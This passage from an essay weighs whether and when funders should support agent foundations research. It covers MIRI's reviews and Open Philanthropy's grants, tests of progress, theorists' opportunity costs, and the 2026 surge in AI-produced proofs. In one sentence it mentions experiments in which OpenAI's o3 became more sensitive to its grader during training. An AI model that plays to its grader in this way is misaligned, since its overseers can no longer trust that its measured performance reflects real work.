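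MIRI also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they wouldn't have time for the long discussions needed to understand the work. If so, the bad reviews were almost no evidence against MIRI's work, since a useful theory was about as likely to get them as a useless one. But this also weakens the case for funding a pilot, because a funder would need some other way to judge it. Open Philanthropy looked for one and found nothing convincing beyond the long conversations it was already having with MIRI and other AI safety researchers.

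One critic thought the simpler explanation was that the research wasn't very good. Some of the reviewers had worked with MIRI before, and Dewey remained unconvinced after spending 100 hours on the agenda. MIRI blamed some of this on its own poor explanations. Halfway through the process, Dewey wrote down what he thought MIRI meant, and both sides discovered many misunderstandings. Any funder can easily do the same, and should do it in the first week.

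### What makes a theorem impressive?

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers of MIRI's papers how long somebody else would need to get similar results. One paper was about making predictions when the answers arrive after longer and longer delays. One reviewer thought any competent graduate student could derive its main results "in a day or two". Another thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof, because the published one had gaps. They also disagreed about whether the problem was new. One knew of no other work on unlimited delays, and the other cited earlier theorems that allowed them.

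Soares agreed that this was a small result. He didn't find its companion paper, *Inductive Coherence*, very compelling on its own either. The paper on delays showed how to learn from patterns, such as how often each digit appears in pi. *Inductive Coherence* showed how to respect logic, so that two claims that can't both be true never have probabilities adding up to more than 1. MIRI was surprised to find that the simplest method for doing either one interfered with doing the other. Working on this conflict led to logical induction, which does both.

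One of the funder's advisors noticed that the conflict might be more interesting than the papers. But most of the reviewers graded the papers one at a time, so they could be right about each paper and still miss the progress.

Yudkowsky objected to judging theory by its difficulty. He predicted, in an email that Soares published, that the techniques people eventually use to make AI safe will have very simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long, and that reviewers will think they could have come up with them. He sees complicated proofs as a sign that researchers are still confused. He thinks most of the benefit comes from stating problems so clearly that others can see they are unsolved.

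He may be right, but a funder can't use this as a test. Most ideas that look obvious really are obvious, so she would need some other reason to think a simple result mattered.

Open Philanthropy's question about relevance was also slightly wrong for a hedge. The funder asked its advisors how promising the work was compared with other approaches to safety, which is a sensible way to choose a main plan. The advisor who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* was unenthusiastic but listed some ways it could still matter. AI might become radically different from the systems people expected, or takeoff might be so fast that any preparation would be extremely valuable. Defenders want the theory for these futures. A funder who wants a hedge should ask reviewers how useful the theory would be in them, and separately how likely they are.

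### From $500,000 to $7.7 million

Open Philanthropy thought it could justify giving MIRI any amount between nothing and $1.5 million a year. It gave $500,000, partly because its assessment of the research might be wrong. It also wanted to credit MIRI for drawing early attention to the alignment problem, bring more people into the field, and compensate MIRI for its staff's time on the review. It expected to stop renewing its support within two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research.

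In October 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone so well qualified who was so enthusiastic. Its advisors were still sceptical on balance, but it was now much more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. It had also made other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less about seeming to endorse MIRI's approach. The money was conditional on MIRI raising the other half of its budget elsewhere, according to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*.

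One enthusiastic review is fairly weak evidence when experts disagree so much about even the small papers. The review is also better evidence that logical induction is good mathematics than that it will make AI safer, and the funder had doubted both.

After Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI, one of MIRI's critics bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds on whether the next review would be more favourable, with the winner choosing a charity to receive the money. Shulman won and chose MIRI, and the critic concluded that MIRI was doing better than he had thought. But the bet was on Open Philanthropy's opinion, which a single reviewer had done a lot to change. A bet on something the theory was supposed to achieve would have been more informative.

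In 2019, Open Philanthropy granted MIRI a further sum of about $2.65 million over two years, and in 2020 it granted another $7.7 million. A committee set both amounts by combining its members' judgements. Both announcements refer readers to earlier ones for the arguments for and against the funding. MIRI calculated that the 2020 grant and the rest of the 2019 money came to $4.38 million a year, about 60% of its expected budget. By July 2022, Open Philanthropy had given MIRI over $14.7 million in total, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

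Annual support therefore grew almost ninefold, but in its published explanations the funder cited only one new piece of evidence about the research, the 2017 review. The committee may have had good private reasons. In 2018 MIRI had started keeping most new research confidential by default, which left outsiders with even less to judge. The grants were also for general support, so they don't show how the funder judged agent foundations in particular.

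MIRI scaled back its alignment research while it reconsidered its strategy in 2021 and 2022 (MIRI 2024), and later reported doing only a small amount of technical alignment work in-house (MIRI 2025). Its leaders had decided that the theory would take too long, a judgment no outside reviewer had been in a good position to make. A funder should take such admissions seriously because researchers have little reason to talk down their own work, but can't rely on getting them.

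Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made $40 million available for technical safety research in 21 areas. Its *TAIS RFP* (2025) especially favoured some areas and set a high bar for proposals in others. The areas closest to agent foundations were conceptual clarity about the risks of powerful AI, new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence, and the theory of inductive biases, which are a training method's tendencies to favour some solutions over others. Theorists could apply, but many of the other areas involved studying existing models, where it is easier to see whether a project has worked.

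### Neither mathematics nor science

Alex Altair thinks many people misunderstand agent foundations because it is neither quite mathematics nor quite science. In *Agent foundations* he explains that mathematicians can value a theorem that describes nothing in the world, while scientists need theories that fit their observations. He is trying to understand something real by almost entirely mathematical methods, and he doesn't yet know which mathematical objects to use. He believes he already has enough information about agents from ordinary life and needs to understand it better.

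Altair compares this to computer science. People invented the first general-purpose programming languages before they built general-purpose computers, and they have also worked out much of the theory of quantum computing in advance.

A funder of agent foundations can check that a proof is correct, but not that it is about the right thing, and there are no experiments to look at.

One commenter compared agent foundations to string theory, which physicists can't test directly because the energies involved are too high. The commenter thought the field's researchers reason about idealised superintelligence, use people and existing AI mainly as examples to fit their models to, and make no testable predictions about current or near-future systems. Altair replied that he is trying to develop a theory that does make such predictions. After a little over three years he didn't yet have one to check,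 and he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more.

Another critic argued that people remember the elegant mathematics that later became useful and forget the much larger amount that never did. A defender answered that most experiments also lead nowhere, and that a few ideas like Einstein's thought experiments and Turing's machines account for a large share of scientific progress. The critic replied that when an experiment fails, scientists find out that they were wrong. Someone who can't think of a relevant experiment could keep proving theorems indefinitely without finding out. This is a serious problem for anyone who funds theory for its option value, because a pilot project has option value only if the funder would be able to see it failing.

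Altair's computing example was also less helpful than he thought. He had described Alan Turing's 1936 paper as part of an effort to build better computers. Commenters pointed out that Turing was answering a question in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert, and Altair accepted that he might be wrong. Hilbert's question gave Turing a clear standard of success, which most work on agent foundations lacks.

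### Answering a question somebody else asked

A funder could ask whether theorists have answered questions posed beforehand. Soares gave examples in his reply to the reviewers, including whether different programs can cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma without becoming exploitable, and the grain of truth problem from game theory.

In a repeated game, a player who gives some probability to the strategies the others use can learn to predict them. But the others are also trying to predict the player, so the player has to consider strategies as complicated as its own. Game theorists had found only small sets of strategies for which this works. In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein constructed a set that includes every computable strategy, using a tool that MIRI's researchers had developed for agents that reason about each other.

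This is good evidence of progress because the problem came from outside MIRI and is a version of Emmy's problem of modelling a world that contains her. Soares gave the paper a better than 40% chance of a good outside review. Open Philanthropy left it out, although he gave lower odds to all the papers it did examine.

The test can still mislead. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper made progress on a difficult problem, but the people who admired the work doubted that it mattered for safety. Researchers should therefore say in advance what developers would do differently if they had the answer. The test can also mislead if researchers list questions they have nearly solved, or switch to an easier question when they get stuck. The paper on delayed answers showed that no method could meet the usual standard, then openly switched to a weaker one and met it under strong assumptions. Such switches are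 normal in mathematics, but a funder may not notice that the question has changed.

If Yudkowsky is right that most of the value comes from posing new problems clearly, this test would miss most of it.

### Winning over outsiders

Adoption is harder to fake, because outsiders who use an idea spend their own time on it. Soares said the proof-checking work was meant to encourage developers of verification software to make tools for systems that change themselves. A funder could easily have checked a few years later whether they had. In 2016 the follow-up project was going slowly because the underlying software needed more development first.

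Low adoption doesn't show that a theory is useless, though. MIRI chose problems that didn't suit established fields, since it expected those fields to solve their own problems without its help. Outsiders may also have no use yet for ideas about AI systems that don't exist.

High adoption can also be misleading. Machine learning researchers might take up an idea because it is elegant or makes AI more capable, and neither makes AI safer. Donations are even weaker evidence of progress. Open Philanthropy knew that people might see its grants as an endorsement, so it could learn little from donors who gave to MIRI because Open Philanthropy had done so.

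A critic's change of mind is a more interesting sign of progress. Richard Ngo coined "realism about rationality" to name a belief he doubted, but he commented under *Agent foundations* that he now endorses something very close to that belief. A funder should still care more about his reasons than about his change of mind, and nobody has counted the people who moved in the other direction.

### Predicting what real models do

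The critics' preferred test is whether a theory successfully predicts something about real AI. One researcher answered the commenter who had mentioned string theory with his own prediction about language models and random programs, which he based on Solomonoff induction. The prediction could have failed, but many people who have never heard of Solomonoff induction would also expect a language model to be good at spotting patterns. Because the prediction was likely to succeed whether or not the theory was useful, its success should change a funder's mind only slightly.

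A prediction is most informative if people who don't know the theory would get it wrong. In the experiments on OpenAI's o3, a model became more sensitive to its grader during training. A good theory of how training changes a model's aims should help people predict which of two new training methods will have the larger effect on this sensitivity. Theorists and ordinary machine learning researchers could write down forecasts before each experiment, and a funder could compare their scores over twenty or thirty experiments. The forecasts have to come first because theorists can adjust a flexible model to fit almost any result they already know.

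This test would be unfair to some theories. Altair thinks current models don't show the phenomenon he is studying, and a correct theory of much more capable AI might not help explain today's models. The test can also be too generous, since a theory could predict very well how models learn from text and be no help in understanding their goals. Theorists could easily score well by choosing the questions where their theory is safest, so somebody else should choose the questions.

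### Arriving at the same idea separately

In 1936 Turing, Alonzo Church and Emil Post each published a definition of what a person or machine can compute by following fixed rules. The definitions looked very different but turned out to be equivalent. This is a large part of why mathematicians believe the three men found the right concept, which no experiment could have shown. This kind of agreement is probably the most suitable evidence for deconfusion, which aims to find better concepts and not necessarily to predict anything.

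Agent foundations has a weaker example in the logical induction criterion, which implies both of the abilities that MIRI's researchers had struggled to combine. It is encouraging that one definition has so many consequences that people had wanted separately. But this isn't independent convergence, because the same small group found the problem, the pieces and the solution.

Independence is hard to find in such a small field. Its researchers read the same essays and often work with the same people, so they may agree because they began with the same assumptions. Even researchers in separate fields can agree for a bad reason. Economists and AI researchers both like to model agents as maximising expected utility, partly because it makes the mathematics manageable.

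A failure to converge is just as hard to interpret. One of Altair's critics suggests that computation may be unusual in having such a neat definition, and that people have failed to formalise many other ideas that seemed intuitive. Agency could be another such idea, though some of its competing definitions might still be useful. Testing for convergence would also miss a correct idea that only one person has had so far.

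### Requiring more than one kind of success

A funder can do better by combining tests. Suppose she adds a second test to the pilot that is as unreliable as the first, costs nothing extra and makes independent mistakes. A useful theory passes both 36% of the time, and a useless one 4% of the time. If she scales up only after two passes, the pilot is worth

−2 + 0.1 × 0.36 × 80 − 0.9 × 0.04 × 20 = +0.16

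A theory that passes both tests has a 50% chance of being useful, which is just enough to make it worth funding again. One that passes only one test has about a 14% chance, which is too low to justify the full programme. However, by requiring both, the funder turns away almost two-thirds of useful theories.

The calculation works only if the mistakes are independent. Two reviewers with the same background would probably make the same mistakes. A better pair of tests would be whether a theory solves a problem from game theory and whether its predictions about real models beat other researchers' forecasts, because a theory could easily pass one through luck or good salesmanship and still fail the other.

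She also needs a deadline. Altair's work can't pass or fail until he has a theory, and he hasn't said when that will be. This may be acceptable to a funder hedging against a distant danger, but one who is paying to learn should agree with the researchers at the start on what they expect to show within, say, two years, and on what would make her stop funding them. Open Philanthropy did set conditions for renewal in 2016, but MIRI could meet them by having a new positive impact of some other kind, which very few organisations would fail to do.

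## What does the work cost, and what else could its researchers do?

Agent foundations costs little money because its researchers need little beyond their salaries, while people who run experiments on AI models also need engineers and computing power. One supporter compares the field to the mathematical theory of evolution, which is far cheaper to fund than the study of real genomes. But few people can do this kind of mathematics well, and some of them could be doing other work on AI safety. A funder who pays them to do theory gives up what they would have achieved elsewhere.

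### Eight people, or eighty

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 67 active organisations that do technical research on AI safety, with the equivalent of 604 full-time staff. Three of them work on agent foundations: Dovetail Research with five people, CORAL with two and Orthogonal with one. Those eight people make up 1.3% of the total. The paper also lists MIRI's team, which had ten people before it closed in 2024. On these figures, agent foundations lost more than half its jobs while technical safety research overall grew by about 21% a year.

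The numbers are the author's guesses, based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. The list mainly covers organisations, so it misses most people who work alone, including those who left MIRI to become independent. One reader noticed that the author had always revised earlier counts upward, and suggested that the true total might be 50% to 100% higher.

The research consultancy Arb drew the boundaries differently in its *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). The review also names eight people under agent foundations, though not the same eight, and lists eight other theoretical agendas. In one, researchers try to prove that a safety method would work if it had unlimited resources. In another, they ask whether different minds arrive at the same concepts. Arb's estimates for these eight agendas add up to between 14 and 73 full-time researchers, and some people appear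 under more than one.

By contrast, Arb counts more than 500 people working on iterative alignment. The total is that high because it includes the teams at AI companies that carry out the later stages of training. The growth analysis counts only 85 safety researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but even by that count experimenters greatly outnumber theorists.

A funder looking for a hedge should mostly use the narrow count, because some of the wider theory is about today's kind of neural network. The Alignment Research Center, for example, wants to predict a network's rare behaviour from its inner workings. That could be very useful, but it would not protect against a new kind of AI that works differently.

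### What the salaries come to

In 2016, Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year, which works out at $250,000 to $375,000 for each new researcher. At $300,000 each, eight theorists would cost $2.4 million a year. Pay has risen since then, but even twice that amount is small next to current funding. Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and $2.4 million is about a quarter of 1% of that.

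Transformer calculated in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that Open Philanthropy spent only about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The same eight salaries would have been a fifth of that narrower total. A funder with a fixed budget for alignment research should use this smaller figure, though people who call theory cheap usually have the larger one in mind.

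Theory can look even cheaper at universities. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) gave $500,000 to help set up Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, which works on the foundations of decision theory and game theory. The grant, which runs from 2021 to 2025, comes to roughly $100,000 a year. That can't pay for the eight people in Conitzer's group, as counted in the growth analysis, so somebody else must cover most of the cost.

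### Who gets the new money

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project, an international fund, in July 2025. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund's first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. AISI's *The Alignment Project* gives the total as over £27 million, an average of about £450,000 per project, with grants ranging from £50,000 to £1 million.

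The fund is open to theoretical work. In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, UK AISI says it deliberately concentrated on areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates. But its *Our priority research areas* sorts the work by academic discipline, from most theoretical to most empirical, so the categories give no figure for agent foundations. Many of the alignment questions are about scalable oversight and debate, which are ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

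AISI describes three of the winning projects. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI that proposes and checks hypotheses and has as little agency as possible. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make them easier to predict. All three projects involve a good deal of theory, but none is agent foundations in the narrow sense.

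AISI has also funded work much closer to agent foundations. Arb lists it as a funder of the learning-theoretic agenda, an attempt at a mathematical theory of agents that would cover both humans and AI. About three people work on the agenda. Its other funders include Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

The $40 million call for proposals that Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy) made in 2025 was mainly for machine learning research. Its 21 areas included the three closest to agent foundations and one other with a theoretical side, examining a model's internals to estimate how often it will misbehave. Open Philanthropy expected a typical project to last 6 to 24 months, which would have suited few people in agent foundations. Altair's theory, for example, has already taken longer.

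Theory, broadly defined, is no longer poorly funded. Transformer puts ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which seeks mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do, at £59 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $29 million to AI that year. It counts mathematics research separately, so the AI total may omit some theory.

The funding is also less dependable than the totals suggest. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* mentioned a second round of the Alignment Project, but by August AISI thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes a fund that gives individuals and new projects $5,000 to $200,000, which would suit an independent theorist, but the fund is in transition and may pay late.

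### The case for doing something else

Anyone good enough to make progress on agent foundations could probably do other work well. They might study how neural networks work inside (interpretability), find better ways to supervise and test models, or advise governments. All of these can bring results within a year or two.

Vladimir Nesov has argued that theory is worth starting even if powerful AI is close, because AI systems could finish it. A commenter replied that, in that case, deep theory takes time from work on current models or on policy. The commenter guessed, without any calculation, that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful, and also suspected theorists of looking for reasons to carry on with work they already enjoy.

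Paul Christiano's career is the best example for this side. He moved on from agent foundations and helped develop training from human feedback. It's hard to believe he would have had as much influence by staying with the theory. But he is an extreme case, and people remember him because the move worked out.

David Manheim, who had reviewed the arguments for highly reliable agent design with Rice, answered the objection in 2023. He thought safety research on language models was not very short of money, though he wrote that funding it would do more good if it were. He also thought mathematicians were less suited to experiments on neural networks than to theory, and that they might do better to switch if they were equally suited to both. He added that timelines are short only if governments fail to slow AI development, and that having little time makes every approach, including experiments,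 less likely to succeed.

His claim about money looks stronger now than when he made it. In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered substantially more than $40 million if enough good applications came in. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that Longview, another large funder, directed more than $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 total. AISI turned away most of its 800 applicants, but that doesn't show that another £27 million would have bought work of the same quality.

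Saving $2 million by funding theory is not much of an advantage, though, if good projects and people to run them are harder to find than money. So Manheim's defence depends mostly on his other claim, that the researchers are not interchangeable.

### Where theorists have gone

Several people have moved from this kind of theory to machine learning. Jan Leike, who helped solve the grain of truth problem in 2016, was leading Anthropic's Scalable Alignment team when Arb compiled its 2025 review. Ramana Kumar, who co-wrote the paper on programs that trust their successors, later worked on safety at DeepMind, where he helped write a study of AI systems that learn the wrong goal. Evan Hubinger, another team leader at Anthropic, used to work at MIRI, though much of his research there was already about machine learning.

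Others have stayed. Arb still lists Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Scott Garrabrant as doing theoretical work in 2025, more than a year after MIRI closed its team. We can't tell from their choices whether they believe in the work, don't want to do anything else, or would be less good at anything else.

The people who moved show that switching is possible, but they are a poor guide to how the average theorist would do. Leike had studied reinforcement learning for his doctorate, and Kumar came from software verification, so both had useful skills before they switched. A list of successful team leaders would also leave out anyone who tried to switch and gave up, such as a pure mathematician who left interpretability after six months.

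Some theorists wouldn't move to other AI safety work if they stopped doing theory. The early contributor who calls agent foundations an extremely fun field worked at Google while he was a research associate at MIRI. He joined the programme for the mathematics, found less of it than he had hoped, and left later that year. If someone like him stops doing theory, AI safety probably gains nothing. The same is true of Bergemann and Morris, who would presumably go back to ordinary economics.

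### A theorist's full price

The full cost of hiring a theorist is the salary plus the value of the theorist's next best work, minus that work's expenses. Suppose he costs $300,000 a year and the funder values his theory at $800,000 a year, after allowing for the chance that nothing comes of it. He could instead work on interpretability, where a specialist produces $2 million of value a year and costs $500,000, including computing power.

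If the theorist would be as good at interpretability as the specialist, his work on it would be worth $1.5 million after expenses. Funding his theory means giving that up as well as paying his $300,000 salary, so the theory costs $1.8 million in total and is worth $800,000. If he would be only a quarter as good, his interpretability work would produce $500,000 of value and cost $500,000. The funder would then give up nothing by having him work on theory instead, and the theory would cost only his salary.

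| How good he would be at interpretability, compared with a specialist | Value of that work after expenses | Full price of his theory | Gain or loss from funding the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good | $1.5 million | $1.8 million | −$1 million |
| Half as good | $0.5 million | $0.8 million | 0 |
| A quarter as good | 0 | $0.3 million | +$0.5 million |

The invented values matter less than how easily the answer changes. Whether the same theory from the same person is worth funding depends on what he would do otherwise, which a funder can often find out by asking him. She should be reluctant to draw a good experimenter into theory, and much more willing to support a mathematician who would otherwise go back to number theory.

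The commenter's guess about timelines can matter more than any of this. If short timelines cut the value of theory to a tenth, the $800,000 becomes $80,000, which is less than the researcher's salary, even before counting what else the researcher could do. A funder who gives short timelines a 50% chance would value the theory at $440,000 on average. If interpretability kept its full value, she should fund theory only by people who would be less than about a third as good at interpretability as a specialist. Manheim would reply, fairly, that interpretability also loses value when time is short, but experimenters can usually produce something within a year.

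### Bringing people into the field

Dewey had a further reason to prefer other research. In *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*, he expected most of the value of his technical safety grants to come from producing more people who understood both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's theory interested few AI researchers, so it was unlikely to attract many of them.

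He also saw two points in its favour. Other funders and researchers were likely to neglect it, so his money would make more difference there. And MIRI could expand as soon as it had the funds, whereas other safety grants took up a lot of his staff's time. He ended up thinking MIRI was about the right size, big enough to keep producing evidence about whether the theory would apply and to give other researchers a chance to take an interest. He was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

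According to the growth analysis, the estimated number of people in technical AI safety grew from about 300 in 2022 to about 600 in 2025, while policy and other non-technical work grew from 100 to 500. Recruiting is still useful, but it's a weaker reason to pass over theory than it was in 2017, and theory has become more neglected since then. If MIRI in 2017 was about the right size to keep work on the question going, today's eight people and a few independent researchers may be too few.

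How many researchers would be enough depends on the kind of problem. In a discussion with readers, the growth analysis's author gave the Apollo programme, with about 400,000 people, and the law of universal gravitation, with Newton alone, as two extremes. Defenders of agent foundations tend to hope their problem is nearer to Newton's. But Newton had Kepler's laws to work from, and in Kitcher's model of critical mass a very small group can get almost nowhere.

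The Alignment Project offers a better way to recruit theorists than MIRI had. MIRI asked people to accept unfamiliar problems and an unfamiliar view of the future. AISI wrote the project's questions for economists, mathematicians and others in the language of their subjects, and hundreds applied. Most of them would not otherwise be working on AI safety, so recruiting them takes little away from other safety work. If theorists can describe their problems in the same way, for example by stating the problem of trusting a successor as a question in mathematical logic, they could recruit without competing for machine learning engineers.

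### Could the theory make AI more capable?

Manheim counts agent foundations among the safety research least likely to help build more powerful AI. That would be an advantage, since faster progress leaves less time for everything else. But one reader who otherwise agreed with him had kept several ideas private for more than a year because they seemed too useful for building AI. The reader asked how anyone could tell beforehand whether studying hypothetical planning methods would lead to better planners.

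The worry has precedents. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter developed a mathematical definition of intelligence in the 2000s, and Legg went on to co-found DeepMind. One commenter argues that their work helped people understand what general AI would be. Another suggests that expected utility theory, which treats a rational agent as maximising a single quantity, probably sped up reinforcement learning. Bloem had a similar worry about his own experiment with random strings.

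None of these cases shows that theory did much to speed up AI. DeepMind's best-known systems relied heavily on neural networks and computing power, and Bloem's gains were modest. But a theory that explained how capable agents reason could probably also help developers build better ones. Supporters would have less reason to expect a theory to help make agents safe if it were no use for building them.

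The alternatives also risk speeding up AI, and so far they have done so more than agent foundations has. Training from human feedback began as alignment research and helped turn language models into products. Richard Ngo thinks experimental alignment work has sped up AI a great deal and that conceptual work favours safety much more, though he admits he has yet to explain why. Another commenter believes the interpretability research most likely to produce deep understanding also makes AI more capable.

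A funder who agrees that interpretability research does harm by speeding up AI should subtract that harm from the value of the theorist's other options. Suppose a specialist's interpretability work does $2 million of good and $500,000 of harm a year, for a net value of $1.5 million, and a less able researcher does proportionately less of both. If the theorist's work is worth $1 million a year and does no such harm, theory is the better choice for anyone who would be less than two-thirds as good as the specialist at interpretability, rather than less than half as good. If the theory is also dangerous, this advantage shrinks or disappears. The funder could let the theorist keep risky results private, as MIRI did, but his progress would then be even harder to judge.

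## Should the work be done now, or left until AI can do it?

A funder can support agent foundations now or later. Researchers may solve the wrong problem if they do the work too early, but nobody can use the results if they arrive too late. Since 2026 there has been a new reason to wait, because AI systems now prove major theorems and may soon do in an afternoon what would take a mathematician a year.

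### What a late start can't make up for

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord 2014) considers when people should work on dangers that could destroy humanity or ruin its future. Ord's main reason for delay is that people see the near future more clearly than the distant future. Someone who spends ten years trying to make AI safe may discover that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought research on a specific danger could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

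Other kinds of work are more valuable early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, it helps to find out soon. An hour spent recruiting people could bring in a hundred hours of work later.

Ord's remaining reason for starting early is what he calls serial depth. Some projects have many stages, and each must be finished before the next can begin. A builder who is late can hire more workers, but they can't put up the tenth floor before the ninth. Similarly, MIRI's researchers began looking for logical induction only after discovering that two earlier methods interfered with each other, and extra mathematicians could not have started on that problem before someone found it.

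This timing argument suits agent foundations best, but Ord was less certain of it than of anything else in his essay. The business examples he knew of suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most. On balance he favoured spending the next decade mainly on recruiting and choosing a direction, and leaving most research on specific dangers for later. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a danger is credible or that makes the subject respectable to academics.

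When Ord wrote, surveyed experts gave 2040 as their median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, the "later" he recommended is already here. His point about nearsightedness also fits agent foundations rather well. In 2014 nobody could have known that the most capable AI would come from large networks trained on text, and much of the theory from that time doesn't describe them. Someone who starts today can see much more clearly what she is trying to make safe, unless she is preparing for a new kind of system. In that case, she is about as nearsighted as the theorists of 2014.

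*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a different argument for early work, one that doesn't depend on some work having to be done before other work. Nobody knows when AI will arrive. If it arrives late, many other people will have worked on its safety by then, and one more year of work will add little. If it arrives soon, only people working now can help, so each of them matters more.

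He assumed that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the effort people put into it. Under that assumption, an extra year of work is worth a tenth as much on a problem that will receive ten times as much work in total. He then compared safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in the 50 years after that. By the median guesses of a few colleagues, early arrival was 0.22 times as likely, current work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and the later problem would receive 10 times as much work. The ratio of the two values is therefore

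0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

so work on the early case was worth about three times as much. In his other model, work done now attracts more work later, and the later case came out about 50% ahead. He concluded that the two were of similar value and that people were perhaps neglecting the early one.

This argument supports starting soon, but not necessarily on theory. It most favours work that would help if AI arrived early, and a theory that takes decades to finish would not help in that case. Cotton-Barratt's model favours agent foundations only if people can finish the theory quickly, or if something else can finish it for them.

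### The pilot with a deadline

The pilot in the earlier example cost 2 and had a 10% chance of leading to a full programme that cost 20 and returned 100. Its expected value was +6, assuming the full programme always finished in time.

Suppose a theory that has proved itself in the pilot has only a 50% chance of being ready before people need it. The pilot is then worth

−2 + 0.1 × (0.5 × 100 − 20) = +1

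Halving the chance of being ready cuts the value of the pilot by five-sixths, because the funder still has to pay for all the research. At a 40% chance, the pilot only breaks even. Below 20%, she would not start the full programme even after a successful pilot, so she would lose the 2 she spent on the pilot.

Small delays therefore matter. If each year of waiting lowers the chance of being ready by five percentage points, a funder who starts the pilot now gains 1, one who starts in two years gains nothing, and one who started two years ago would have gained 2. These figures depend on the research costing as much in two years as it does today, which is no longer safe to assume.

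### The falling price of a proof

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's internal Claude models. This conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300 problems, only a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

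A funder can use an AI's proofs without trusting the AI. A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can check each one mechanically, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains. Mathematicians usually write such proofs in a language called Lean. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Lean community and the people behind Mathlib, its shared library of definitions and theorems, have verified the Riemann proof.

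Until recently, translating an ordinary proof into this form was slow and tedious. In September 2026, a swarm of Anthropic's AI agents did it for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, writing about 13 million lines of code. Quanta Magazine reports that by November the company could do the same job in 30 hours. A startup called Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof tens of thousands of pages long that no human had fully understood, and found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

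Proofs have also become cheap. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and in October released results on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, including them raises the cost to roughly $1,000 to $11,000 per result. A theorist's salary of $300,000 would then pay for about 28 to 280 results.

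The comparison is unfair to the theorist, who does more than prove theorems. A funder also can't choose which problems the model will solve, since it got results on fewer than one in ten. And some results cost much more, such as OpenAI's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, which didn't come from its standard procedure. But if much of a theory programme consists of proving difficult theorems, it would be strange to pay people to prove all of them in 2027.

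### When is a lower price a reason to wait?

Suppose AI will soon reduce the cost of the full programme from 20 to 2, and the chance of being ready in time stays at 50%. A pilot that people carry out today is then worth

−2 + 0.1 × (0.5 × 100 − 2) = +2.8

The pilot becomes more attractive as theory gets cheaper, and the funder gains nothing by delaying it. She can pay people to do the pilot now and leave the expensive part to AI.

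She has a reason to wait only if the pilot will also get cheaper. If AI reduces its cost from 2 to 0.2, and the late start does no harm to the chance of being ready, waiting is worth

−0.2 + 0.1 × (0.5 × 100 − 2) = +4.6

Waiting remains the better choice until the late start pushes the chance of being ready below 32%.

The case for waiting depends on whether AI can do the early, exploratory part of the research, in which people work out what the theory should be about and whether it would be useful. How good AI becomes at the rest matters less.

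### Knowing what to prove

Few problems in agent foundations are like the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians can state exactly but have not proved. Dovetail Research, one of the few organisations in the field, says in *Our research agenda* that its problems "do not come with well-defined success criteria", so the task is to find good definitions.

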